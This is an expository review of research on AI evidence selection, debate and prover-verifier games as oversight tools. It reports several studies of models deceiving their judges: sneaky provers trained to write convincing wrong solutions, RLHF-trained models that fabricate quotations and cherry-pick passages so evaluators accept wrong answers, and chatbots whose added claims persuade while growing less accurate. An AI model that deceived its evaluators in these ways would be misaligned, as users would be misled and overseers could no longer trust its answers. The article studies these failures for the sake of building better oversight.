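The article reports an August 2026 test of 100 legal questions about a German hydrogen pipeline, 22 of which the project's files didn't settle. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with both selectors on very different data identified 20 of those 22. The same model without this training identified 11, Claude Opus 4.8 identified 16, and Opus 5 identified 6. The trained model gave only 5 wrong verdicts across all 100 questions, against 15 for Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was the most accurate overall, so the trained model must have declined to answer at least ten questions that the files did settle.

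These gaps in the files arose without a selector trying to mislead anyone. Someone who wants to support a false answer can show the judge a few sentences out of thousands, and can keep searching for ones that convince it long after its training has ended. The guarantee covers only the helpful selector used in the test, and the measured soundness covers only the hostile one, so neither applies to a new selector.

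Training against a perfect hostile selector still couldn't solve the lease problem. The judge can receive the same three clauses letting the tenant leave early whether or not page 212 takes that right away. It can reject the claim in both cases, which reduces completeness, or accept it in both, which reduces soundness.

### Practising on difficult evidence

Evidence can also be difficult without being hostile, like the documents that Sun and colleagues reward their selector for finding. If $\hat p$ is the share of the reader's attempts that are correct and $c$ is the target share, such as one half, the reward for difficulty is

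$$\min\left(\frac{\hat p}{c},\;\frac{1-\hat p}{1-c}\right)$$

Documents that fool the reader every time earn zero reward, so the selector learns to avoid the most misleading selections, which are the ones a hostile selector would look for.

The resulting practice still helps the 7-billion-parameter Qwen reader, and it helps other readers too. After three rounds, the average gain over ordinary fine-tuning was 3.8 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen reader and 6.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. These gains can't come from a private code between the selector and the reader, because the tests give the reader ordinary search results and don't use the selector.

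Training the selector improved the average result only slightly. On three of the tests, the full method averaged 44.2%, compared with 42.2% without the selector's training. On HotpotQA, the reader did better without it, scoring 41.9% instead of 38.8%. Leaving out the reader's fine-tuning lowered scores much more, as did keeping training questions that were far too easy or impossible. The tests contained no deliberately misleading selections, so they don't show whether such selections would mislead the reader.

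### Provers that write their own arguments

The same game works with models that write arguments instead of selecting text, where the arguing model is called a prover and the judge a verifier. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems with known answers. One large model played two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover earned a reward for convincing solutions that were correct, and the "sneaky" prover for convincing solutions that were wrong. A much smaller judge started afresh in each round and trained on solutions from all earlier rounds.

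The judge became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested it with three new attacks, each using a separately trained sneaky prover. When the judge had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. When it had a thousandth, two attacks kept exposing weaknesses until late in training. A judge as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a similar model can predict its mistakes more easily.

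Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, also became better at judging the helpful prover's work as training went on. They became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. So the training produced a more reliable judge and helpful prover, but also a model better at deceiving people.

A judge can learn to resist a hostile model by recognising its style instead of checking its claims. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that ranked being correct (or, for the sneaky prover, incorrect) above being convincing, and the judge stopped improving steadily. They suspect that the two provers developed different styles, so the judge could tell them apart without checking the maths. A judge of selected evidence could likewise learn to recognise its training opponent's habits, then accept equally misleading evidence from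 a selector with different habits.

Kirchner and colleagues define soundness over every possible prover from the same model family, but their experiments could try only a few, and they call their attacks "far from complete". The definition doesn't cover provers from newer, more capable families. *Neural Interactive Proofs* has since brought several such games into one framework and tested them on a graph puzzle and on checking code with language models.

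The proofs that inspired these methods are much stronger, because their soundness holds against any prover. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) uses them to test how well AI agents can prove things to a judge with fixed rules. In one example, the prover claims that two networks of points and lines have different structures. The judge secretly picks one network, shuffles the names of its points and asks the prover which network it picked. A capable prover can always tell if the structures differ, but if they are the same, even an infinitely capable prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

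This works because the judge asks a question whose answer it already has. Someone reading three clauses from a lease has no such question to ask, so testers can only measure how well a judge resists the hostile selectors they have built.

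## Do systems rewarded for convincing people learn to misuse evidence?

In the early 2020s, OpenAI and DeepMind each trained a question-answering system on people's approval of answers with quotations. Unlike the 2019 selectors, which were assigned an answer to support, these systems also chose the answer, so their reward favoured the one they could support most convincingly.

### Quotations as part of the answer

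*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll and look for a phrase on a page. It could also save a quotation with the page's title and domain, but only if the quoted text appeared on the page. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotations.

About 6,000 human demonstrations taught the model to use the browser. People then compared pairs of answers to the same question, each with its own quotations, about 21,500 times. They also recorded more detailed judgements, but training used only their overall verdicts. A reward model learned to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these verdicts:

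$$P(\text{people prefer A to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If one answer scores one point higher than another, raters should prefer it 73% of the time. The largest system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite from a language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite sends the question to Google, reads long stretches of the top results, and writes an answer followed by one quotation. After brief training, the model copied its quotations exactly about 75% of the time. To guarantee exact copies, the software only lets the model write quotations that match a passage in the document word for word.

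Because the answer comes first, the probability of a response splits into two parts:

$$P(\text{answer, quotation}\mid\text{question, documents})=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, documents})\times P(\text{quotation}\mid\text{answer, question, documents})$$

The second part selects evidence to support the answer the model has just written. Menick and colleagues point out that someone could also supply the answer and have the model find only a quotation for it.

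Raters judged separately whether each answer was plausible, meaning it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. GopherCite's answer to why strawberries have their seeds on the outside was that they are the only fruit that do, and it included a quotation stating this. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain anything. Another answer gave a date for the day the pubs ran dry in a poem, but the quoted lines mentioned no date, so it was plausible but not supported.

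Raters also said which of two responses they preferred. The reward model learned to predict these preferences, as well as whether a response was both plausible and supported. It received the chosen quotation but not the document, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to have the same information as a human user.

The ratings did vary with the quality of the evidence. In one comparison, raters saw known correct answers to 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, paired with evidence chosen in different ways.

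| Evidence shown with the right answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A random sentence from the Wikipedia article | 3.5% |
| The article's first sentence | 19.1% |
| The sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| The passage a human annotator had chosen | 83.5% |

GopherCite's own answers and quotations scored 80.0% when the reward model picked the best of 64 attempts, and 50.4% when the system gave its first attempt. Its best result on questions that call for an explanation was 67%. On these questions, answers from the version trained by reinforcement learning became less plausible as the reward model chose among more candidates, which may be mild over-optimisation.

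### Supported but false

Every answer in that table was right, so the results don't show how raters treat a wrong answer with a good quotation. TruthfulQA is a better test, since it asks questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers to these questions plausible and supported. Other raters, who saw the same answers without the quotations but with lists of known right and wrong answers, rated 22.4% of them truthful.

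Since 77.6% of the answers weren't truthful, at least 36.9% of all answers must have been untruthful but still rated plausible and supported. So at least three in five of the answers rated plausible and supported were untruthful.

GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, quoting a page about the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, quoting a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The quotations are genuine, and neither source was wrong about its own subject. Raters' comments suggest they knew that such answers weren't literally true, although they had been instructed not to mark an answer they knew to be false as supported.

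Careless rating explains only part of the problem. Hardly anyone publishes a page saying that Red Bull can't make you grow wings, and people who write about a misconception often believe it, so a system that must quote something has little to quote for the right answer. By contrast, when GopherCite was asked how much of the brain people use, it found an article debunking the ten per cent myth and answered correctly. A reward for supported answers favours truths that someone has written down over those too obvious to need writing.

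GopherCite can decline to answer when the reward model's score is low. On Natural Questions, the share of plausible and supported answers rose above 90% when it declined about 30% of the questions. Declining helps when the system can't find a good quotation, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the answer about Red Bull, because the score depends on how well the quotation seems to support the answer.

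WebGPT did much better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, where 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. The two teams rated answers differently, so the comparison is only approximate. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering and their instructions to prefer reliable sources, while GopherCite used whatever Google returned. WebGPT still sometimes relied on very poor sources. For example, when asked whether you will succeed at something if you dream of doing it and make a wish, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

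Both teams warned about cherry-picking. Nakano and colleagues wrote that their training rewards the model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even when these don't fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. They also expected citations to make its answers look more authoritative and so encourage over-reliance. Menick and colleagues gave the example of citing a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. Neither team measured how often its system cherry-picked.

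### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the problem directly. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on QuALITY, the long-text reading test. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it, which could include quotations.

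The researchers tried two reward models. A task-specific one was trained on people's ratings of answers and arguments about QuALITY stories. A general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. Neither was designed to reward deception, and the researchers wanted to know whether it would emerge anyway.

Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training. They could consult the story, had three minutes per question, and earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one. In a separate experiment, a model learned to write programs and was rewarded when they passed two very simple tests. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

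| Reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific, QuALITY | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General, QuALITY | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Simple tests, programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance, even though they used their full three minutes both before and after training.

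The table also shows indirectly which answers gained approvals. Approving one more wrong answer raises both approval and error, while approving one more right answer raises approval and lowers error. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, the change in approvals of wrong answers is half the sum of the changes in approval and error, and the change in approvals of right answers is half their difference. On that assumption, the task-specific reward raised approvals of wrong answers by 10.8% of all answers and lowered approvals of right answers by 4.8%. The general reward raised approvals of wrong answers by 8.4% and of right answers by 1.0%. In programming, practically all the new approvals went to wrong programs.

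Wen and colleagues also read the arguments and found that the model made up evidence both before and after training, though before training the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one example, the trained model argued that open-access journals would bring publishers more money. It offered a long quotation, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, with figures for how much open access would add to the British and American economies. An evaluator agreed because of the statistics. But gains to a national economy are little evidence that publishers would earn more, so the quotation would have been poor support even if it had been genuine.

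Another question asked whether the Belphins, who rule Earth in one of the stories, are robots (the correct answer) or an alien race. The untrained model argued for aliens with a quotation about people being happy, which an evaluator dismissed as irrelevant. The trained model quoted passages about the Belphins coming from beyond the stars, and the evaluator accepted them. The trained model cherry-picked much as the 2019 selectors did, and the evaluator didn't catch it despite having the story.

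As a check, Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for giving known right answers. Accuracy rose, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after approval-based training. The QuALITY arguments stayed unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on these experiments. When they repeated the training with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model, which Wen and colleagues had published, already chose B 88.5% of the time.

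The apparent reason is that the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, with none of the story.

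In most cases, then, the model didn't have enough information to work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check the answer it gave. This left little room for correctness to improve, so approval could rise without a matching gain. A model given only the opening of a story also has to invent any quotations from the rest, and a reward model without the story can't penalise it for this.

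Chandna and colleagues reran the QuALITY experiment that used the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

They also withheld the story again while keeping the new model and the smaller changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the story accounts for most of the improvement. But they no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as accuracy falling as the reward rises. Some change other than the story must have been enough to stop it, and they didn't find out which.

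This definition of reward hacking seems too narrow for this question. A model whose reward goes up while its accuracy stays at chance has still become more convincing to the reward model without becoming more correct. Wen and colleagues reported something close to this about people.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would accept more wrong answers from the model with 72% accuracy. They also didn't rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, but they expect the same flaws to matter there because that reward model also lacked the story. They didn't rerun the programming training either, where the flaw was less severe: the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

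The original team replied that they had limited the reward model's information deliberately. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article for every answer either, and that the human judges in earlier work on debate hadn't had the full story. They added that cutting long inputs short is common in training software, and that developers with less computing power than the largest labs may still have to do it. Chandna and colleagues answer that the earlier judges had other help in telling right arguments from wrong ones, and that the paper never mentioned these choices. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it leaves the story out of the other model's inputs too, so a reader couldn't have learned much from it.

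I think both sides are partly right. Withholding the source from the judge is realistic, and it's the usual condition for evidence selectors. Withholding it from the model that answers is much harder to defend, because a developer who noticed a model answering questions about stories it hadn't read would normally fix that.

The human results show that training against a judge who doesn't have the source can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, even to people who do have it, but they don't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model has the information it needs to be right.

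### How much the judge can check

The four systems differ in what the reward model could check.

| System | What the reward model reads besides the question and answer | Invented quotations |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | The saved quotations | Ruled out by the browser |
| GopherCite | One quotation | Ruled out by the software |
| Wen and colleagues | The argument | Possible, and the reward model can't check them |
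| Chandna and colleagues' rerun | The argument and the full story | Possible, but the reward model can check them |

A text search would have exposed the invented quotations in Wen and colleagues' experiment. It would not have flagged the passages about the Belphins, because those really are in the story, and a judge can assess them only by comparing them with the rest of it.

Evaluators had access to the story but not enough time to read all of it. Someone reading 250 words a minute would get through less than a fifth of an average QuALITY story in three minutes. Evaluators could search for a quotation or look at the sentences around it, but they couldn't read everything the model might have left out. A reward model with a long enough input doesn't have this limit, so it is better placed than a hurried person to detect omissions, provided it can read the story accurately.

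The rerun doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's access, because Chandna and colleagues either gave the story to both the model and the reward model or withheld it from both. Wen and colleagues also withheld the full story from both. Neither set of experiments tests the situation that matters most for evidence selection, in which the model has read everything and the judge hasn't. GopherCite comes closer, since it read long extracts that its reward model didn't, but it was trained mostly on questions whose answers are easy to find and quote.

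### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Political persuasion is harder to judge by checking sources, because no set text contains the answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to chatbots that argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The researchers then checked 466,769 factual claims with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web, whose ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

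One part of the study used almost the same method as the learned selectors of 2019. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose the one with the highest predicted effect. The method did not reward accuracy or penalize falsehood.

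The table compares this with three other changes. Persuasion is in points on a 100-point agreement scale, and accuracy is the change in the percentage of claims rated accurate.

| Change | Persuasion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies from open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Open models learn to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.26 (within chance) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
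| Llama 3.1 405B gets instructions to use made-up information | −0.73 (within chance) | −2.51 |

Choosing replies for their persuasiveness made them slightly less accurate. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the reward model increased persuasion by only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less variety to choose from.

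The last row of the table is evidence against the idea that lies persuade better. Telling a model to make things up lowered its accuracy without making it any more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims, which did matter. The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made the March 2025 version of GPT-4o less accurate, with 62% of its claims rated accurate compared with 78% under other instructions.

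A likely explanation is that a model runs out of good facts but keeps making claims. Under the most persuasive combinations of settings, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with overall averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, though the number of accurate claims also tripled, from about five to about sixteen. Similarly, a selector that can only quote will move on to weaker and less relevant sentences if it has to fill more space.

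### More claims than a person can check

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested how far quantity explains AI's advantage over people. It set models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks' notice, with paid time for research, but they still lost. Many of them then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

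The researchers also ran a version of the AI that had to write messages about as long as a debater's, after a similar delay.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
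| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | |

When the AI was restricted to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. This restriction cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were, and of how much they had learned, fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7.

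Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. With only 13 groups, these percentages are rough. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, although the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

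People were very poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05) to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. In the conspiracy experiments, an instruction to be accurate had weakened the false side's case, but the audience didn't impose that restriction. If people can't tell which claims are false, rewarding a model for their approval does little to discourage false claims.

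Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The fading matters less for training, because a reward based on people's beliefs normally uses the beliefs they report right after reading the evidence, when the effect is largest.

Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list may also be more likely to contain the one point that sways a particular person. If so, the persuader is searching for a weakness in that person, much as a selector searches a text for evidence that will convince the judge, except that the person sees every attempt.

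Strictly limiting the number of sentences an evidence selector can quote removes most of this advantage. It also makes it easier for the judge to check each quotation in context. But the limit makes right answers that depend on several facts harder to support.

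## Do rival selectors, one for each answer, lead the judge to the right one?

A rival selector can supply evidence that the first one left out. If one selector quotes three clauses that let the tenant leave early, a selector for the opposite answer earns a high reward by finding the clause on page 212 that takes that right away, so the judge doesn't have to guess what the rest of the lease contains. But every wrong answer also has a selector looking for evidence to support it, and in a long text that selector will usually find some.

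### Revealing a digit one pixel at a time

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested competition by evidence alone on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. Two players see the whole image and claim that it shows different digits, and one of them is right. They take turns revealing single pixels that aren't black, four or six in total, to a judge that sees nothing else. The judge then picks whichever of the two digits it rates as more likely.

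The judge was a small neural network that had already learned to recognise digits from four or six random pixels. The players needed no training. They chose each move by searching through 10,000 possible continuations with full access to the judge, so the experiment shows roughly what very strong players could do.

The table shows how often the judge was right. In the harder version of the game, the liar doesn't commit to a digit in advance and wins if the judge picks any wrong digit.

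| Pixels | Random pixels | No commitment, honest player first | No commitment, liar first | Commitment, honest player first | Commitment, liar first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 51.0% | 68.4% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 67.4% | 81.5% | 87.4% | 90.4% |

With commitment, the averages over both orders are 85.2% for four pixels and 88.9% for six. These can fairly be compared with the results for random pixels, even though the judge chose between two digits in the contest and among ten without it. Irving and colleagues counted an image as a win for the honest player only if that player beat all nine possible lies, in separate games. If every game had used the same pixels, this would have been exactly as hard as picking the right digit out of ten. The honest player gained by showing different pixels against different lies.

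The player who moved second had an advantage because it revealed the last pixel and the other player couldn't respond. Going second gained the honest player 14 to 17 points without commitment, but only about 3 with it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest using this effect as a warning sign. In their mathematical model of such contests, if swapping the order changes the judge's final belief by some amount, the winning answer can be wrong by at least half that amount.

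The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and the easiest were passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An 8 has nearly all the strokes of a 5 plus a few more, so the best reply would be to show a black pixel where the 8 would be white, but the rules didn't allow that. Selectors that quote sentences have a similar problem, because they can't quote what a text leaves out. If a lease gives no general right to leave early, the honest selector may have no clause to quote that says so, while its rival can quote one about tenants who fall ill.

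### Free-for-all and round robin

Perez and colleagues designed two contests for their 2019 selectors. In the free-for-all, the selectors for all the answers add to a single pool of evidence. At step $t$, the selector for answer $i$ picks the sentence

$$e_{i,t}=\underset{1\le e\le |S|}{\arg\max}\; p(i\mid \{S(e)\}\cup E_{*,t-1},Q,A)$$

where $E_{*,t-1}$ is everything that all the selectors have picked so far. This differs from the formula for a lone selector only in the pool, which now includes the rivals' sentences. From its second pick on, a selector can therefore respond to them. All the selectors pick at the same time, so none of them has the last word, and a sentence that two of them pick enters the pool once.

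In the round robin, the selectors meet in pairs, and the judge reads only the evidence from the two in each round. The final score of answer $i$ is its average probability over its rounds, where $n$ is the number of answers and $E_i$ and $E_j$ are the sentences that the two selectors picked in that round:

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}p(i\mid E_i\cup E_j,Q,A)$$

With four answers there are six rounds, and each answer takes part in three. The scores are useful for ranking the answers, but they aren't probabilities, because the four scores can add up to as much as 2.

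### What people made of the pooled sentences

For the test on people, Perez and colleagues used the free-for-all, with each selector choosing one sentence. Readers saw the chosen sentences together, in passage order. On average, they saw 3.3 sentences instead of the whole passage's 18.2 on RACE, and 2.4 instead of 12.2 on DREAM. Five people answered each of 100 questions per collection.

| What people read | RACE | DREAM |
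|---|---|---|
| No text | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| The first few sentences | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| Sentences most similar to the question (fastText) | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Sentences people chose, with no assigned answer | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Rival selectors: word similarity (fastText) | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| Rival selectors: search, BERT-base judge | 69.9% | 83.8% |
| Rival selectors: search, BERT-large judge | 72.4% | 75.0% |
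| Rival selectors: learned, predicting $p(i)$ | 71.6% | 77.8% |
| The whole text | 82.3% | 93.0% |

With about a fifth of the text, chosen by the best selectors, readers closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between seeing no text and seeing all of it on RACE, and about 80% on DREAM. Competition also reversed the harm a lone selector could do. On RACE, people who accepted a single sentence from the learned selector were right 44% of the time, but those who read its sentences for all four answers were right 71.6%.

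It's less clear that the rivalry was responsible. The best results, 73.2% on RACE and 83.8% on DREAM, come from different selectors, and each is the highest of the eight that Perez and colleagues tried. The eight averaged 69.8% on RACE and 77.8% on DREAM. Sentences picked for their similarity to the question, with no assigned answers, did about as well, at 69.7% and 79.1%. The best RACE result came from two selectors that only match words. With 100 questions, differences of a few points could easily be chance, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer rival selectors to a simple search for relevant sentences.

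The selectors also could not respond to each other. Each picked one sentence while the pool was still empty, so it picked the same sentence it would have picked alone. The experiment therefore tests only one way a contest could help, which is by showing the judge the best sentence for every answer.

On DREAM, accuracy was 75.0% with selectors that searched against the larger BERT judge (BERT-large) and 83.8% with those that searched against the smaller one. Perez and colleagues explain this by how well each selector supports right and wrong answers. When used alone, the BERT-large selector had been more convincing for wrong answers and less convincing for right ones. This fits the results for the other BERT selectors on DREAM, which nearly always had higher accuracy in the pooled test when they were more convincing for right answers than for wrong ones by a wider gap. There is no such pattern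 on RACE, where the selector with the lowest pooled accuracy, 65.7%, had one of the wider gaps.

### Helping a weak judge read

Perez and colleagues also used the round robin to help model judges with texts unlike their training texts. They trained one judge on RACE passages of at most 12 sentences and tested it on passages averaging 30, then on long DREAM dialogues. They trained another on middle-school questions and tested it on high-school ones. The judge read 6 to 12 sentences in each round. The table gives the best result for each task.

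| Test | No text | Whole text | Random sentences | Rival selectors | Whole text, judge trained on all of RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long RACE passages | 40.2% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Long DREAM dialogues | 38.5% | 65.0% | 48.2% | 68.9% | 71.2% |
| High-school questions | 40.2% | 50.7% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 63.2% |

On long RACE passages, the judge gained 10 points from reading the selected sentences but only 4 from reading the whole text. About the same number of random sentences helped much less, so the gain came from the selection and not just from shorter input. On passages as short as those it was trained on, the judge did about equally well with the selected sentences and with the whole text. On the high-school questions, it improved most on the types it had done worst on, and got worse on easy ones that only required matching words.

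Training the judge on all of RACE helped far more than selection did. Current models also have no trouble reading 30 sentences, so the gains from selection are mainly of historical interest.

### When both sides have something to show

A longer text gives both selectors more to choose from, which can make their evidence harder to tell apart. In the earlier invented text, each sentence has a 20% chance of looking like strong support for the true answer and a 2% chance of looking like strong support for the false one. Each answer now has its own selector, which shows a strong sentence if it finds one. The judge picks the answer with strong support, and guesses if both or neither have it. Treating all the chances as independent gives these results.

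| Sentences in the text | Only the true answer has support | Only the false answer has support | Both | Neither | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 0.4% | 78% | 59% |
| 10 | 73% | 2% | 16% | 9% | 85% |
| 100 | 13% | almost 0% | 87% | almost 0% | 57% |

If $p_T$ and $p_F$ are the chances that the selectors for the true and false answers find a strong sentence, the judge's accuracy is

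$$\frac12+\frac{p_T-p_F}{2}$$

Accuracy peaks at 86% for a text of about 12 sentences. Beyond that, the true answer nearly always has support already, so further sentences mostly help the false one.

A sceptical judge would do just as well with one selector. Suppose the selector's assigned answer is true half the time, and the judge rejects it whenever no strong sentence appears. The formula for accuracy is then the same as with two selectors. A more trusting judge, who guesses when no strong sentence appears, is right 68% of the time with 10 sentences and 53% with 100. In this example, the rival helps only a judge who doesn't treat the lack of a strong sentence as evidence against the assigned answer.

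A rival also helps the judge know when to be confident. With 10 sentences, exactly one side has strong support in 75% of cases, and that side is right 97% of the time. With 100 sentences, exactly one side has strong support in just 13% of cases, though that side is almost certainly right. A judge who could answer "don't know" in the remaining cases would rarely be wrong, but would seldom give an answer.

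### More sentences, finer grades and replies

Showing more evidence would help most in this example. In the text of 100 sentences, with about 20 strong ones for the true answer and two for the false, accuracy rises from 57% to 97% if each selector may show up to five sentences and the judge counts them. But the full gain requires the sentences to be independent. If strong sentences come in blocks of ten that repeat the same point, accuracy falls to 85%.

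Having the judge grade the strength of each sentence could also help, even if it sees only one per side. Suppose each sentence's score has standard normal noise, sentences for the true answer score 1 point higher on average, and the judge picks the answer whose best sentence scores higher. The judge is then right 76% of the time if each selector has one sentence to choose from, 89% if it has ten, and 95% if it has 100. A longer text helps here because the best scores vary less as the pool grows, while the true answer keeps its 1-point lead. If the noise were heavy-tailed, though, accuracy would fall towards 50% as the pool grew.

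Kovařík and Carey give a general account of what a contest misses when the pieces of evidence are independent. Their judge updates correctly on each piece but takes no account of how the players selected it. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), independent pieces of evidence add up, so each side does best by showing its strongest ones. After $N$ pieces from each side, the judge's log-odds differ from the correct value by

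$$R_N^{\uparrow}-R_N^{\downarrow}$$

where $R_N^{\uparrow}$ and $R_N^{\downarrow}$ are the total strength of the unshown evidence for and against the answer. Cherry-picking by both sides does no harm if they leave out equal amounts. In the text of 100 sentences, one strong sentence from each side cancels out, and the contest omits another 19 for the true answer but only one for the false.

If both sides show their strongest evidence first, the judge can also put a limit on the error, because no unseen piece is stronger than the last one its side showed. Suppose there are 20 pieces, each side shows three, and the last piece from each side changes the log-odds by 0.1. The remaining 14 can then change the log-odds by at most 1.4, which multiplies or divides the odds by about four. With thousands of sentences, the limit would be too loose to use.

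Replies matter when one piece of evidence changes the meaning of another. Suppose page 240 of the lease restores the right to leave early for tenants who have paid their rent. If one selector shows the clause granting the right and its rival shows page 212, the first selector needs another turn to show page 240. Kovařík and Carey call evidence like page 212 distracting when it looks damaging but has an equally good reply. A selector defending a false answer can use up its rival's turns with such evidence until the judge runs out of patience.

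Some questions are also harder for one side. If the tenant may leave only after meeting five conditions, the selector for "yes" has to show that all five hold, while its rival only has to avoid helping. Kovařík and Carey prove that $N$ turns per side are enough when the answer depends on at most $N$ facts, because either player can then reveal every relevant fact. With one more fact, the worst-case error is as large as possible. Even the positive result assumes that the judge interprets every combination of facts correctly, and people reading legal clauses often won't.

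### When interested parties reveal the truth

Economists have studied the same question for lobbyists, sellers and opposing parties in court. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines whether competition brings out all the relevant facts, as is commonly believed. A decision maker who knows which facts matter, understands the parties' motives and reasons strategically may not need competition. Competition is generally not enough for one who lacks this knowledge or skill, but even that person can reach the decision that full information would support if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

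*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes a simple condition from this work. Full revelation is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. Whenever a partial account misleads the decision maker, the party that the truth favours can gain by disclosing the rest. Having one selector per answer appears to meet the condition, since the right answer always has a selector, but a selector that may show only a few sentences often has no room to disclose the rest.

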